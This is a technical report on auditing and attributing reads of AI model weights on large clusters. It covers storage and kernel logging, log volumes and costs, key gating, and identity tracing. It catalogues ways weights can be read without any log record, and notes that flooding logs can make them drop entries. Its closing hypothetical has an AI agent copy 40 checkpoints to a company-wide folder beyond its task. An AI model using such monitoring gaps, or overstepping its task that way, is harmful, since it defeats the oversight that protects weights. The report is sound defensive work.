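|---|---|---|
| Object store on AWS | no | administrators of the cloud account |
| Lustre changelogs | no, and file openings need a further setting | administrators of the metadata server, who can also exempt groups of servers |
| IBM's *Disabling file audit logging on a file system* | no | root users, with one command that the system log records |
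| WEKA auditing | no | storage administrators |
| Key service | yes on AWS, no on some others | administrators of the account or key service |
| Linux audit | no rule for weight files | root users on the server, unless they have locked the rules until the next reboot |
| eBPF | no, needs a separate tool | root users on the server |
| Kubernetes and Slurm | varies by installation | administrators of the control servers |
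| Network flow records | usually no | network administrators |

A company that kept the default settings could load its model thousands of times and record little more than a list of jobs. But the right-hand column names several different groups of staff. If a company turns on more than one recording point and keeps those groups separate, a person who disables one recording point still leaves traces at the others.

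### Reads that leave no record

All of these recording points depend on someone opening a file, requesting a key or moving data over a monitored network. Programs often receive weights without any of these events.

Linux keeps recently read files in spare main memory, called the page cache, so a server can read weights again without fetching them from storage. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how long a 16 GB model took to start from shared network storage and from local storage. The times were almost the same, 11.07 and 10.90 seconds, because the data came from memory in both cases. On a restart like this, the storage machines may send no weights, so the read wouldn't appear in their byte counts or in the network's flow records. The kernel could still record the opening of the file, but a program that already had it open or mapped wouldn't need to open it again.

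Training clusters work the same way on a larger scale. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyzed a training run on 60 servers. Each server loaded about 200 GB of checkpoint and training data into its page cache in roughly the first 25 minutes of a session. Network storage traffic then fell almost to zero, except during periodic saves. One session lasted 165 hours before a GPU memory error stopped it, and the storage system would have had reads to record for well under 1% of that time.

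Servers can also pass weights directly to one another. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a way to start new copies of a model from one that is already running. The running copy exports a 64-byte handle to its block of GPU memory. A GPU on another server in the same rack uses the handle to map that memory, which takes about 10 milliseconds, and then copies the weights across. In tests on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, this loaded the weights into up to eight new copies at once in about 0.32 seconds. None of the new copies opened a weight file, so storage and key-service logs would not have recorded them. The only natural place to record these transfers is the software that hands out the handles.

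Reinforcement learning makes this kind of transfer routine. Inference workers use the model to attempt tasks, trainers adjust the weights according to how well the attempts went, and the workers then need the new weights. Older systems passed the weights through storage, where a file system could have logged each read. *Laminar* (2025) reports that this became impractical for large models because preparing one 4 GB piece for storage took about 8 seconds and moving it over an ordinary network took another 10 to 20. Laminar instead keeps the weights in the main memory of the inference machines, which creates more copies outside any file system.

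Other systems skip main memory too. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), trainers sent weights straight to the GPUs of every inference copy after every second training step, without using storage or main memory. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports updating a trillion-parameter model in 1.3 seconds, from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs. It uses a form of remote direct memory access (RDMA) in which the sender's network card writes into the receiver's memory without involving software on the receiving server. Linux audit or an eBPF program on that server would therefore have no event to record for each transfer.

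Traffic volume is an unreliable substitute for those missing records. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes a method that sends only the weights that changed, making updates up to about 100 times smaller with no loss of accuracy. At that ratio, an update to the 2 TB model would be about 20 GB. An update would be useless on its own, but a thief who already had an earlier copy of the model could keep it current with a series of them.

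Reads of backups and snapshots can be logged, but administrators often exclude them. A snapshot is a frozen view of a disk or file system at one moment. Weights may appear in it under a different path, so a logging rule on the original directory would miss reads of them. Backup software may also copy blocks without opening files. On AWS, reading blocks from a disk snapshot through its direct interface is a separate type of data event, so a customer who logs only object reads will miss it. The Lustre manual suggests exempting backup machines from logging so that they don't flood the log. It also describes mounting a storage machine's disk directly for maintenance, and data read that way would bypass the metadata server and its changelog. Training can also produce many copies of the weights. The training run in *From Detection to Recovery* saved 523 checkpoints in 55 days, and its shared storage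 grew by more than 500 TB.

For these reasons, a log often records only the first release of the weights to a server. Investigators should therefore treat a logged load as the start of a period in which anyone controlling that server could have copied the weights. To know when the period ended, the company also has to record when the server cleared the weights from its memory and disks. Few of the features described above would record this.

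### Could every load go through one logged gate?

A company could require a key from the key service for every load of weights from storage. The training program would encrypt each checkpoint with a separate key when saving it. The key service would release that key to one named job at a time, and only after writing an audit record. Copies in the object store, shared file system, snapshots and backup tapes would be unreadable without the key, so unrecorded reads of them would matter much less.

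RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights at rest and in transit. Its appendix of controls for weights in deployment also recommends regular backups but includes no control for logging reads or key requests. A company that already encrypts its weights has much of what it needs for such logging, so separate keys and a log of their release would be a fairly small addition.

Once the job has the key, however, the server holds readable weights, and a root user there could copy them or save the key for later without passing through the gate again. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by encrypting memory while programs use it and releasing keys only to approved software. *Amulet* (2025) describes the steps for a model on a customer's own device: the hardware proves what software it is running, the device downloads the encrypted weights, and a protected area of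 the processor decrypts them with a key from the first step. A cluster would have to do this across thousands of servers and GPUs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks confidential computing fourth in importance among its priorities, and warns that designers have to reconcile it with model loading, communication between servers, monitoring and performance.

The most serious drawback is lower availability, because no server can load the model from storage if the key service fails. A failure is most harmful after a power cut, when all 3,125 copies in the example cluster need keys at once and the key service may also be restarting. HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used key service, refuses requests if audit logging is on and it cannot write to any of its logs. This is the right behavior for a gate, but a logging fault could then stop the model from loading, as with a shutdown under AU-5. The company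 would need several independent key servers and an emergency copy of the keys, and it would have to guard that copy as another route to the weights.

The effect on research speed depends mostly on whether a person has to approve each key release. The training run in *From Detection to Recovery* had 23 abnormal stops in 1,294 hours, and sessions took an average of 33 minutes to load. An automatic key release would add only a few seconds to each load. Waiting an hour for approval after each stop would have left every GPU idle for another 23 hours, or about 1.8% of the training time. So automatic approval makes sense when a job restarts from its own checkpoint. The cluster could require a second person's approval only for unusual requests, such as an interactive session that asks for the finished weights.

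Researchers would lose some freedom even with automatic approval. Someone comparing 40 checkpoints in an afternoon would have to run the comparison as a declared job with permission for all 40, and a quick script outside the scheduler would fail. Conversion and fine-tuning programs would also have to encrypt what they write. If even one program saved an unencrypted copy, the weights could be read without passing the gate, and a researcher in a hurry would be tempted to write such a program. These restrictions are probably justified for finished models and late checkpoints, but they are harder to justify for small experimental models that nobody would steal.

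Direct transfers between GPUs need a different arrangement, since the weights never return to storage and a separate key request for each transfer would be too slow. In *fabric-lib*, a controller decides at the start of the run which training GPU will send which weights to which inference GPU. The company could require approval of that list once, then log it and any later changes. This would add almost no time to a 1.3-second update. But the log would show only the planned recipients, and a compromised trainer could still send the weights somewhere else.

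## How many records would a large cluster produce?

The number of records depends mostly on what counts as an event. With the same servers reading the same weights, the example cluster could produce fewer than two million audit records a day or more than ten trillion.

Suppose each of the 3,125 running copies reloads the model once a day, opening files 500 times per reload, and each record takes up 1 KB. If the company records every file opening, the cluster produces about 1.6 million records a day (3,125 × 500). A day's records take up about 1.6 GB, so a laptop could hold about a year's worth.

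After opening a file, a program reads it in pieces, which are typically about 1 MB for large files, according to the storage vendor Qumulo. At that size, loading one copy of the model takes 2 million reads, and loading 3,125 copies takes 6.25 billion. A log that records each read grows by 6.25 TB a day, 4,000 times as much as a log of file openings.

The most detailed option is to record every system call, which is any request a program makes to the kernel. At an assumed 10,000 calls a second on each of 12,500 servers, the log would grow by 10.8 trillion records, or 10.8 petabytes (PB), a day. Hardly any of these records would concern weights, since programs also make system calls to send network traffic, start other programs and write ordinary files.

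The assumed 1 KB per record is a little high for Linux's audit system and very high for some others. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues found in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) that Linux audit records averaged 850 bytes in a simulation of a mail server, while their own compact format needed 24 bytes. Buisson suggests allowing 125 bytes for each Lustre record, though reading a file produces two records, one when it is opened and one when it is closed.

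Compact records save space partly by storing numbers instead of names. According to HPE's *Common Features of Audit Logs for File System, Table, and Stream Operations*, HPE's logs identify files and users by number because looking up names during logging would slow the system down. A company that does this also has to keep the tables that match numbers to names, or it may be unable to tell which checkpoint a record refers to after someone deletes the file. Even at 24 bytes per record, a full system-call log for the cluster would grow by about 260 TB a day.

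### Restarts and checkpoints

One reload a day is a guess, but changing it makes little practical difference if the log records only file openings. Hourly reloads would produce 37.5 million records, or 37.5 GB, a day. The count would also rise if each of a copy's 32 GPUs had its own process that opened all 500 files to pick out its share. That would produce 50 million records a day with daily reloads, or 1.2 billion records (1.2 TB) with hourly reloads. 1.2 TB a day is a lot for one log, but it is still less than logging each 1 MB read would produce with daily reloads.

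Hardware failures add very little to the reloads on inference servers. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM. If that means 2–5% of servers, the example cluster would have 8 to 21 failures a day. Each would force one copy to reload, so they would add at most about 10,500 file openings a day, less than 1% of the daily total.

Training is different because one failed GPU can stop a job that uses the whole cluster. The published failure rates come from jobs of different sizes, so the last column of the table scales them to 100,000 GPUs.

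| Source | Published rate | Failures a day at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, on about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | 29 |
| Meta's Llama 3, on 16,384 GPUs | 419 interruptions in 54 days | 47 |
| Estimate for 100,000 GPUs | one failure about every 30 minutes | 48 |
| Meta, at 100,000 GPUs | one failure every 18 minutes | 80 |

The first and last rows come from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), the second from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), and the third from *From Detection to Recovery*. Meta's failure rate at 100,000 GPUs is almost three times what you would expect from its rate at 32,000 GPUs, so failures may grow faster than the number of servers.

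*The Ghost in the Datacenter* also reports a much higher count from ByteDance, which detected 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs. Few of these can have required full restarts, because ByteDance lost only 3% of its training time, an average of about six seconds per failure.

Salpekar and colleagues divide their cluster into 10 to 20 replicas, groups of GPUs that each hold the full training state. If the 14 TB training checkpoint consists of 3,500 files of 4 GB, and all 20 replicas reload it after every failure, each restart involves 70,000 file openings. With 80 restarts a day, recording each opening would produce 5.6 million records, or 5.6 GB, a day. Recording each 1 MB read instead would produce 22.4 TB a day.

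Saving checkpoints more often adds few records, because saving writes the weights rather than reading them. Meta's job saves its state every 100 steps, and each step takes about 20 seconds, so it saves about 43 times a day. If an evaluation program reads the weights from each checkpoint once, it adds about 22,000 file openings a day.

A more efficient recovery method would eliminate most of these records, although GPUs would still read the weights. In the system that Salpekar and colleagues built, only the replica with the failed GPU restarts, and its GPUs fetch their state over HTTP from the memory of healthy ones. With 20 replicas of 5,000 GPUs each and 80 failures a day, there would be at least 400,000 transfers between servers daily, none of which opens a checkpoint file. The company would have to log the HTTP requests instead, which would be easy at this volume.

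### What a year of records costs

Large AI companies already handle logs far bigger than a record of every file opening would be. *How OpenAI Reduced Fluent Bit CPU Usage by 50%*, a case study from the open-source software foundation CNCF, reports that OpenAI processes more than 9 PB of logs a day. ClickHouse's *Scaling observability at Character.AI* (2025) gives a figure of over 450 PB a month, or about 15 PB a day, for Character.AI, which has thousands of GPUs. ClickHouse sells the database that Character.AI uses, so it has a reason to advertise large numbers. Both figures are for operational logs, which engineers use to find faults, and probably include few records of weight reads.

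A log of file openings would take up 1.6 GB a day, adding less than a millionth to OpenAI's volume. Logging each 1 MB read would add about 0.07%, and logging every system call would more than double the volume. The example cluster would produce nearly four quadrillion system-call records in a year. ClickHouse says its own logging platform holds over a quadrillion rows.

The price of keeping records depends heavily on how quickly someone needs to search them. For bulk storage, the table applies an assumed price of 2 cents per GB per month to a year of accumulated records. The last column uses the list price of Datadog, a monitoring company, which its competitor ClickHouse quotes as $2.50 per million events plus 10 cents per GB. That price covers only 30 days of searchable storage for each record, and a large customer would get a discount.

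| Event recorded | Records a day | Held after a year | Bulk storage, per year | Searchable for 30 days, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each file opening | 1.6 million | 570 GB | $140 | $1,500 |
| Each 1 MB read | 6.25 billion | 2.3 PB | $550,000 | $5.9 million |
| Each system call | 10.8 trillion | 3,900 PB | $950 million | $10 billion |

Cost is not a good reason to leave file openings out of the log. Even if duplicate copies and staff made the cost a hundred times higher, it would be trivial next to the cost of the GPUs. Logging every 1 MB read is affordable but hard to justify, because adding a byte count to the record made when each file closes would provide most of the same information. No company would pay to log every system call for a year.

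NIST's draft planning guide does not help with this budget because Scarfone and Souppaya were still asking reviewers whether it should cover storage costs.

### How much logging slows the servers

The delay from logging also depends on how many events the company records. *Ellipsis* (2022) measured how long Linux's audit system delayed one very simple system call across 1,000 repetitions. Recording the call added at most about 100 microseconds. When a rule excluded the call from the log, the delay was 1 microsecond or less.

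Even at the full 100 microseconds each, recording 500 file openings would add only 0.05 seconds to loading the model. Each server also makes 500,000 reads of 1 MB to load its 500 GB of weights, and recording all of them would add 50 seconds. At 10 GB per second, that would double the loading time, though a program that makes several reads at once would be delayed less. Recording 10,000 system calls a second would fully occupy one processor core on every server.

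Tests of whole workloads support the same conclusion. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) tested eBPF programs on a 24-core machine. Recording file creations raised processor time by 8–9% in a test that wrote 50,000 files of 512 KB, or about 26 GB in total. Recording new connections or new processes raised it by less than 2% in tests that created them. A server in the example cluster loads more data from far fewer files (500 GB from at most 500 files), so recording its file openings should raise processor time by a far smaller percentage.

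Less evidence has been published for file systems. NetApp's *What impact does full file operation auditing have on NFS/SMB cluster performance* describes the effect on latency and processor use as marginal in the company's own tests of Windows file sharing, and larger when customers turn auditing on widely. In a 2023 mailing-list exchange, a Lustre user recalled presentations that mentioned a slowdown of about 5% in metadata operations, but had never measured it.

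A busy logging system can also drop records, which is worse for an audit log than being slow. Houssel and colleagues tested five research systems that record activity across a whole machine. One, eAudit, recorded 81 types of system call without losing any records, and added 12% to processor time in the file test. The other four lost 90–100% of their records in most tests. Zhao and colleagues ran deliberately heavy workloads on virtual machines with 36 cores and found that QuickLog2, a system based on Linux audit, lost over 90% of its records in most workloads, while their own system lost almost none.

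These tests produced far more events than loading weights would. But they show that a company that tries to record everything may get a less complete record of weight reads than one that records only file openings. An intruder might also create a flood of harmless events so that the important ones are lost.

Collecting the records also takes processor time. CNCF reports that OpenAI's log collectors ran short of processor time on the busiest machines, so they dropped logs. The collectors were checking a file's size after every line a program wrote to it. Changing one setting halved their processor use and freed 30,000 cores, which implies they had been using about 60,000.

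### What each kind of reduction destroys

A company can shrink its log by logging only selected events, combining records, sampling them or moving them to cheaper storage. Most of these methods come from performance monitoring, where typical events matter more than rare ones.

Selecting events before the system records them saves the most processor time. In a test that started 50,000 processes, Houssel and colleagues found that recording events from only one container (an isolated environment for running a program) raised processor time by 0.45%, compared with 1.66% for recording everything and filtering afterward. But a log limited to the inference container would miss an administrator who read the same files from outside it. For weights, selecting by file and recording every reader is safer, though it still leaves out what the program did next, such as compressing the files or opening a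 network connection.

Combining records works well if the summary keeps the right fields. *Monitoring Extreme-scale Lustre Toolkit* (2015) gives an example that writes one line per job every five minutes, with read and write speeds and the number of machines, but no file names. An investigator could see that a job read a lot of data, but not whether that data was the weights. This format would also reduce the number of records only modestly, since one line every five minutes for each of 3,125 running copies makes 900,000 lines a day, more than half the number of file openings.

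A better summary for weights has one record per file and process, with the start and end times and the total bytes read. That turns 4,000 reads of 1 MB into a single record. The summary omits the order of the reads and which parts of the file the program skipped, but those details would matter only in unusual cases, such as when a thief takes only the 2-byte weights from a training checkpoint. Even then, the byte total would show that the program had read about a seventh of the file.

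Removing duplicate records is riskier. Zhao and colleagues tested a version of their system that drops a record if the same process made the same call with the same arguments less than a second earlier. This cut the added processor time by a further 34% on average. But an ordinary read call specifies the open file, a place in memory and a length, not the position in the file. A program that reads 4 GB in 0.4 seconds, in 1 MB pieces and into the same place in memory, could therefore leave a record of only one 1 MB read.

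Some tools also drop events that undo each other. *Icicle* (Pan, Chard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps an up-to-date index of the files on Lustre or IBM Storage Scale. If a file is created and later deleted, the system can drop both events because they don't affect the final index. If a thief copied a weight file, sent the copy away and then deleted it, the reduced stream might not show the copy at all. The company should send the original events to the audit log before any such tool processes them.

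Sampling keeps only a fraction of the records. According to ClickHouse (2025), OpenAI began sampling its operational logs aggressively after a new image feature raised log volume by 50% overnight in March 2025. If the example cluster kept a random 1% of its file-opening records, a thief who opened all 500 files would still leave at least one record 99% of the time, but one who opened 30 files would leave no record 74% of the time (0.99^30). In either case, investigators could not determine which files the thief had opened. Sampling would also save less than 1.6 GB a day, so there is no good reason to use it on file openings.

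Tiered storage moves older records to cheaper, slower systems without deleting them. ClickHouse reports that about 80% of searches of OpenAI's logs cover only the last two days, so OpenAI keeps those days on disk and moves older logs to bulk storage. A theft investigation is more likely to need records from months ago. At 10 GB per second, reading a year of records would take about a minute if they covered file openings, but more than two and a half days if they covered every 1 MB read. Investigators could still lose old records if a company replaces them with summaries when it moves them, or deletes them once the cheaper tier also becomes expensive.

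### Stop the run or lose the records?

Under AU-5, each organization decides what its systems do when logging fails. For a training run on 100,000 GPUs, stopping the run whenever logging fails is expensive. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the run costs $200,000 an hour. Salpekar and colleagues report that restarting a job of this size takes up to 10 minutes, or about $33,000 of GPU time. An abrupt stop also loses the work since the last saved checkpoint, about 17 minutes on average, which raises the cost to roughly $90,000.

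The company could occasionally afford to stop the run, which costs $4.8 million a day. But if the log collector on each server failed only once a year, the cluster would have 34 collector failures a day. If hardware problems interrupted the run 29 times a day, the lowest published rate, a rule that also stopped it for every collector failure would more than double the number of restarts. The rule would also let anyone who could crash a log collector halt the training, and engineers would soon want to switch the rule off.

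The argument for stopping is that someone could read the whole model during a short gap in the log. One server reading at 10 GB per second could read all 2 TB of weights in 200 seconds, so after a ten-minute gap the company could not rule out that this had happened. In the first few minutes of a gap, it might not be able to tell sabotage from an ordinary fault.

However, stopping the run does little to prevent such reads, because the stored copies stay just as exposed and every replica reads the checkpoint again when the run restarts. Refusing only new reads, as suggested earlier for inference, would let the run continue until it next needed its checkpoint. At the published failure rates, that would happen within 18 to 50 minutes on average, and training would then stop if the log were still down.

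Local buffering gives the company more time when the central log is down, because each machine writes its records to its own disk and sends them once the log returns. Lustre already works this way. It keeps each record on disk until the collecting program confirms receipt, according to *Taking back control of HPC file systems with Robinhood Policy Engine* (2015). If that program stays down, the records pile up, and Rémi concluded that administrators must monitor their size continuously.

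How long a buffer lasts again depends on the level of detail. With one record per file opening, a server in the example cluster produces about 125 KB a day, so years of records would take up very little disk space. Recording each 1 MB read takes 500 MB a day, which is still manageable. Recording every system call takes 864 GB a day, enough to fill a 4 TB disk in less than five days.

While records are buffered on a server, an intruder who controls it may be able to delete them, and live monitoring cannot act on them. The company also has to notice when records stop arriving. An inference server may open its weight files in one burst and then none for the rest of the day, so a broken collector looks just like a quiet server. The memorandum by Young required federal agencies to monitor their log streams for disruption. Each server could send a short "still working" message every minute. The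 cluster would produce 18 million of these messages a day, more than ten times the number of file openings, but the company could discard them as they arrive and record only the gaps.

A reasonable policy would treat the buffer as a grace period of perhaps an hour. During that hour, training and inference jobs could reload their own weights, with the records held locally. The storage system would block every interactive request and any job that had not read those files before. If the central log was still down after an hour, someone authorized to spend $200,000 an hour would have to decide whether to extend the period, and the company would record that person's name and reasons outside the failed system.

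## Can a weight read be traced to a person and a job?

A storage system can identify whatever connected to it, which is usually a program on a server. To find the person behind the read, an investigator has to work back through the records of several other systems, and each record must share a field with the next.

### Following one read back to a person

The table shows what each system would need to record for the example read from the first section, the evaluation service's request for file 217. A workload identity is a credential for a particular job or service. Here it is a certificate, a signed document that ties an identity to a cryptographic key.

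| System | Fields it must record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Login service | employee number, device, sign-in method, session number | employee 3096 signs in at 13:41 and gets session 5107 |
| Job submission | session number, job number, checksum of the script, model requested | session 5107 submits job 8841 at 13:52 |
| Scheduler | job number, servers, start and end times | job 8841 starts on server 412 at 14:02:50 |
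| Workload identity service | job number, server, certificate number, expiry time | job 8841 gets certificate 77A2 at 14:02:55, valid for an hour |
| Storage system | certificate number, job number, server, file, bytes returned, outcome | certificate 77A2 reads 4 GB of file 217 at 14:03:22 |

The investigator starts at the bottom. Certificate 77A2 leads to job 8841, the job to session 5107, and the session to employee 3096.

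The link between login and job is easy to lose. Linux gives each login session an ID that every program started from it inherits, even if the user switches accounts. But the scheduler's software starts the job on server 412, so the job often has no login ID to inherit, and the kernel's audit records show the ID as unset. Similarly, Kubernetes's built-in controllers create a job's containers, so the record of a container's creation shows the controller's account, and the investigator has to find the earlier record of the person creating the job.

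If the storage log has no job number or certificate number, an investigator can match it to the scheduler's records only by server and time, so a clock error can point to the wrong job. Suppose job 8840 ended on server 412 at 14:02:48, two seconds before job 8841 began. If the storage system's clock ran five seconds slow, it would stamp a read at 14:02:52 as 14:02:47, and the investigator would attribute the read to job 8840. Many weight reads happen close to a change of jobs because programs load weights soon after they start. Ordinary time synchronization can keep machines in one data center within a few milliseconds of each other, but it can't separate two jobs running on the same server at the same time.

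Lustre can record the job number in its log, the changelog. The client software copies the number from an environment variable, a setting that each program inherits when it starts. But users can change their own environment variables, so an engineer could run a program labeled with a colleague's job number. Comparing the logged number with the scheduler's records would expose a number that belongs to a different server or account, but not one that belongs to another job run by the same account on the same server.

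### Shared accounts

If every server reads weights under one service account, the storage log contains the same identity for every job. One remedy is SPIFFE, an open standard for giving programs their own cryptographic identities. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how SPIRE, software that implements the standard, issues them:

1. A small SPIRE program on each server proves to a central service which server it is running on, for example with a key in a security chip.
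2. The central service sends it the identities it may issue there, along with the conditions a process must meet to get each one.
3. When a job asks for its identity, the local program gets the job's process number from the kernel and uses it to look up properties such as the user ID, file path or Kubernetes account.
4. If the properties match, the local program gives the job its certificate.

The job needs no password to start this exchange, so there is no shared secret for engineers to paste into scripts. But the certificate identifies a single job only if the conditions for issuing it match only that job. If the only condition is a Kubernetes account, every job under that account gets the same identity, and the certificate doesn't show which of them read the weights. To avoid this, the scheduler would have to register each job when it starts and remove the entry when it ends. This would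 be little work if each of the 3,125 running copies reloads once a day.

These credentials are short-lived. By default, certificates last one hour and tokens, a simpler form of credential, last five minutes, according to SecureW2's *Workload Identity*. CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* presents short lifetimes as the defense against stolen keys, because a thief can't use a key after it expires. For weights, even five minutes is too long, because one server can read the whole model in 200 seconds. Short lifetimes still help the investigation, because a credential stolen from a job can only have been used for reads during a known period. SPIFFE recommends certificates over tokens where possible, because anyone who intercepts a token can use it.

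### Services acting for someone else

A certificate for the evaluation service doesn't show which researcher asked the service to test a checkpoint. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard, describes a way to record this. The service sends an identity server two tokens, one for the person it is acting for and one for itself, and can get back a single token that contains both identities. The storage system can then log the read as "evaluation service, for employee 3096."

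Jones and colleagues call this delegation, as opposed to impersonation, in which the new token contains only the researcher's identity and the storage system can't tell the service from the researcher. RFC 8693 allows both. The request doesn't have to include the service's own token, and the identity server's policy determines whether the new token contains both identities, so a company could adopt the standard and still be unable to tell which service read the weights.

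A read is harder to trace through a longer chain, such as when a researcher instructs an AI agent, which calls the evaluation service, which calls a storage gateway. A token can list the earlier participants, but according to the first version of a draft for the IETF, the body behind the standard, these entries are informational only and RFC 8693 doesn't define how to preserve or check the path. The second version, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), proposes six formats, three of which let a recipient verify the chain. In the others, the services only declare it. The draft lapses on December 17, 2026 unless someone renews or replaces it. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, also found no consistent way to represent these relationships across different kinds of token.

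Parallel file systems generally don't accept tokens of this kind. A company that uses such a file system could instead require the token at the key service before a checkpoint's decryption key is released, then match the key service's log to the file system's log by job number.

### File systems that trust the client

In their usual configurations, Lustre and NFS (a widely used protocol for sharing files over a network) don't verify the user identity that a client machine reports. The client sends a user number with each request, and the storage system applies that user's permissions and logs that number. Anyone with root access on one of the 12,500 servers can therefore switch to user 3096 and read files as that person. Many NFS servers treat requests from root as anonymous, but this doesn't prevent impersonation, because root can switch to an ordinary user number first.

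Both systems can use Kerberos instead. A central server checks the user's credentials and issues an encrypted ticket, and the storage system relies on the ticket instead of the user number. An attacker with root on server 412 could then impersonate only people whose tickets are on that server, rather than anyone in the company.

Kerberos works better for interactive users than for long jobs. Tickets commonly last about ten hours, so the 165-hour training session mentioned earlier would have needed 17. Sites can renew tickets automatically up to a limit, often a week. Beyond that, they usually use a keytab, a file containing an account's permanent key. If administrators copy one keytab to every server, the company again has a shared credential, which doesn't expire on its own.

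### Administrators with root access

An administrator with root access to a server can defeat most of these measures there. They can copy a job's ticket or certificate from memory, or start a program under the job's account and get it a certificate from SPIRE. SPIRE relies on what the kernel reports about a process, and root controls the kernel.

The best remedy is to identify administrators before they become root. Instead of having permanent root access, an administrator requests it for a particular server, gives a reason, and gets a second person's approval. The access expires automatically after an hour or so. If a suspicious read later appears under a job on that server, investigators at least have a list of everyone who had root there at the time.

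*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft overlay that adapts NIST controls to one kind of system, goes further. It requires two people to approve sensitive operations, and for operations on weights, one of them must have the highest of five internal clearances. It suggests enforcing this by splitting a cryptographic secret between them so that neither can proceed alone. The draft also requires GPUs and similar chips to identify themselves with keys built into the hardware, and to authenticate each other without trusting the server they are in. Someone with root access to that server then couldn't pass off another machine as an approved GPU. Current products don't meet the full set of hardware requirements, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that closing the gaps takes years.

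Stated reasons are weaker evidence than they look, because one like "investigating slow storage" could plausibly explain almost any session, and an approver at 3 a.m. will probably accept it. A reason is more useful if someone can check it afterward. For example, a request to replace a failed disk should include a fault number, and the work shouldn't involve opening 500 weight files. Approval also usually covers the whole session, so the approver hasn't agreed to each command.

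### When the submitter has left, or never existed

An inference job may keep running for months after the engineer who started it leaves. If the company then gives that engineer's user number to a new employee, an investigator who looks it up in the current directory will find the wrong person. The company can easily prevent this by never reusing user numbers and by keeping a dated history of who had each one.

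Ending the departed engineer's authority is harder. Jones and colleagues describe token exchange as a one-time event that doesn't tightly link the new token to the original, so disabling the engineer's account may not cancel tokens that services obtained earlier. Each job should have a current owner, and an owner's departure should start a transfer of ownership. The identity service could refuse to renew certificates for a job that has had no owner for, say, 30 days. That would eventually block the job's reads from storage and could take down a service that customers depend on, so somebody will be tempted to assign all the ownerless jobs to one manager. The log must also record the transfer date, because the new owner isn't responsible for earlier reads.

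Jobs started by an automated pipeline may have no human submitter. When a training run saves a checkpoint, a pipeline might start an evaluation job and then a conversion job without anyone's involvement. The person closest to being responsible is whoever approved the pipeline's current version. At 43 checkpoints a day, the rate estimated earlier for Meta's job, one approval on March 1 would cover nearly 12,000 evaluation jobs by December 1.

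For each of those jobs, the log should record the pipeline's version number, the checkpoint that triggered the job, and the number of the job that saved that checkpoint. It should also record the pipeline's inputs, including its list of output folders. If anyone can edit that list without review, the approved code could send weights somewhere the approver didn't intend.

### What a stolen credential does to the evidence

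If a thief uses an engineer's stolen credential to submit a job that reads all 500 weight files, the records will correctly link the read to the job and the engineer's account. They will then identify the engineer, employee 3096, as the person responsible, even though the thief submitted the job.

AU-10 requires non-repudiation as well as attribution, which means that the engineer couldn't plausibly deny the read. In this case, the denial would be true. The same weakness lets a guilty engineer claim that somebody stole the credential. How believable that claim is depends on the type of credential.

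| Evidence for the read | What a thief would need | Could the engineer plausibly deny it? |
|---|---|---|
| Password | a copy of the password | yes |
| Bearer token, which works for whoever presents it | a copy of the token before it expires | yes |
| Private key in a file on a laptop | a copy of the file, or control of the laptop | yes, though investigators could examine the laptop |
| Sign-in with a hardware key that requires a touch | the device and any PIN, or control of the laptop after sign-in | less easily |
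| Job request signed with that hardware key | the device and any PIN, or a way to trick the engineer into signing | with difficulty |
| Job request signed by two people | the same, twice | with great difficulty |

According to FedRAMP's reprint, AU-10(1), an enhancement outside the high baseline, has a blank for how strongly to bind information to the person who produced it. The table's rows are roughly the options for filling in that blank for a job request.

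A touch on a hardware key at 9 a.m. is good evidence that someone with the key signed in then, but malicious software on the laptop could use the open session at 3 p.m. Signing the request itself removes most of this risk, provided the signature covers the script's checksum, the model and the time. Some risk remains because most hardware keys have no screen, so engineers have to trust the laptop to show what they are signing.

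Kerberos is better at protecting access than at proving who made a request. In its usual form, the central server holds a secret key for every user, so its administrators could create a valid ticket for anyone, and an accused engineer could claim that one of them did. With a digital signature, only the engineer's device needs to hold the signing key, and anyone can check the signature.

No arrangement makes attribution irrefutable, and requiring signed requests for all 1.6 million file openings a day would be pointless. When a server reloads its model, attributing the read to a job and an owner is enough. Signatures are worth requiring for new conversion jobs and for the unusual requests that would already need a second person's approval at the key service.

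### Who answers for an AI agent?

AI agents now write most of the code at leading laboratories, and they can submit jobs. If an agent runs under a researcher's account, the record can be misleading even if nobody stole the researcher's credentials. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains identity standards, compares this to giving another person your password. It warns that investigators may be unable to tell whether the person or the agent performed an unauthorized action. Its members report that private equity firms have let AI assistants sign in to email and document systems under a person's account.

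In NIST's *Back to the Future*, Fisher and Galluzzo argue that each agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system operating it. They particularly object to running agents on an employee's computer under the employee's own account, which many developers find convenient. They also object to long-lived API keys and bearer tokens, which don't prove who is using them. In September, NIST (2026) finalized separate guidelines on protecting tokens.

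Giving an agent its own identity makes it possible to log a read as "agent 52, for employee 3096," but doesn't settle who should answer for the read. Suppose employee 3096, a researcher, asks agent 52 to find out why a test score fell. Overnight the agent submits 300 jobs, one of which copies 40 checkpoints to a temporary folder that the whole company can read. The researcher never saw that job. The agent chose to run it, but a company can't discipline or sue an agent, so attributing the copy to the agent explains what happened without making anyone accountable.

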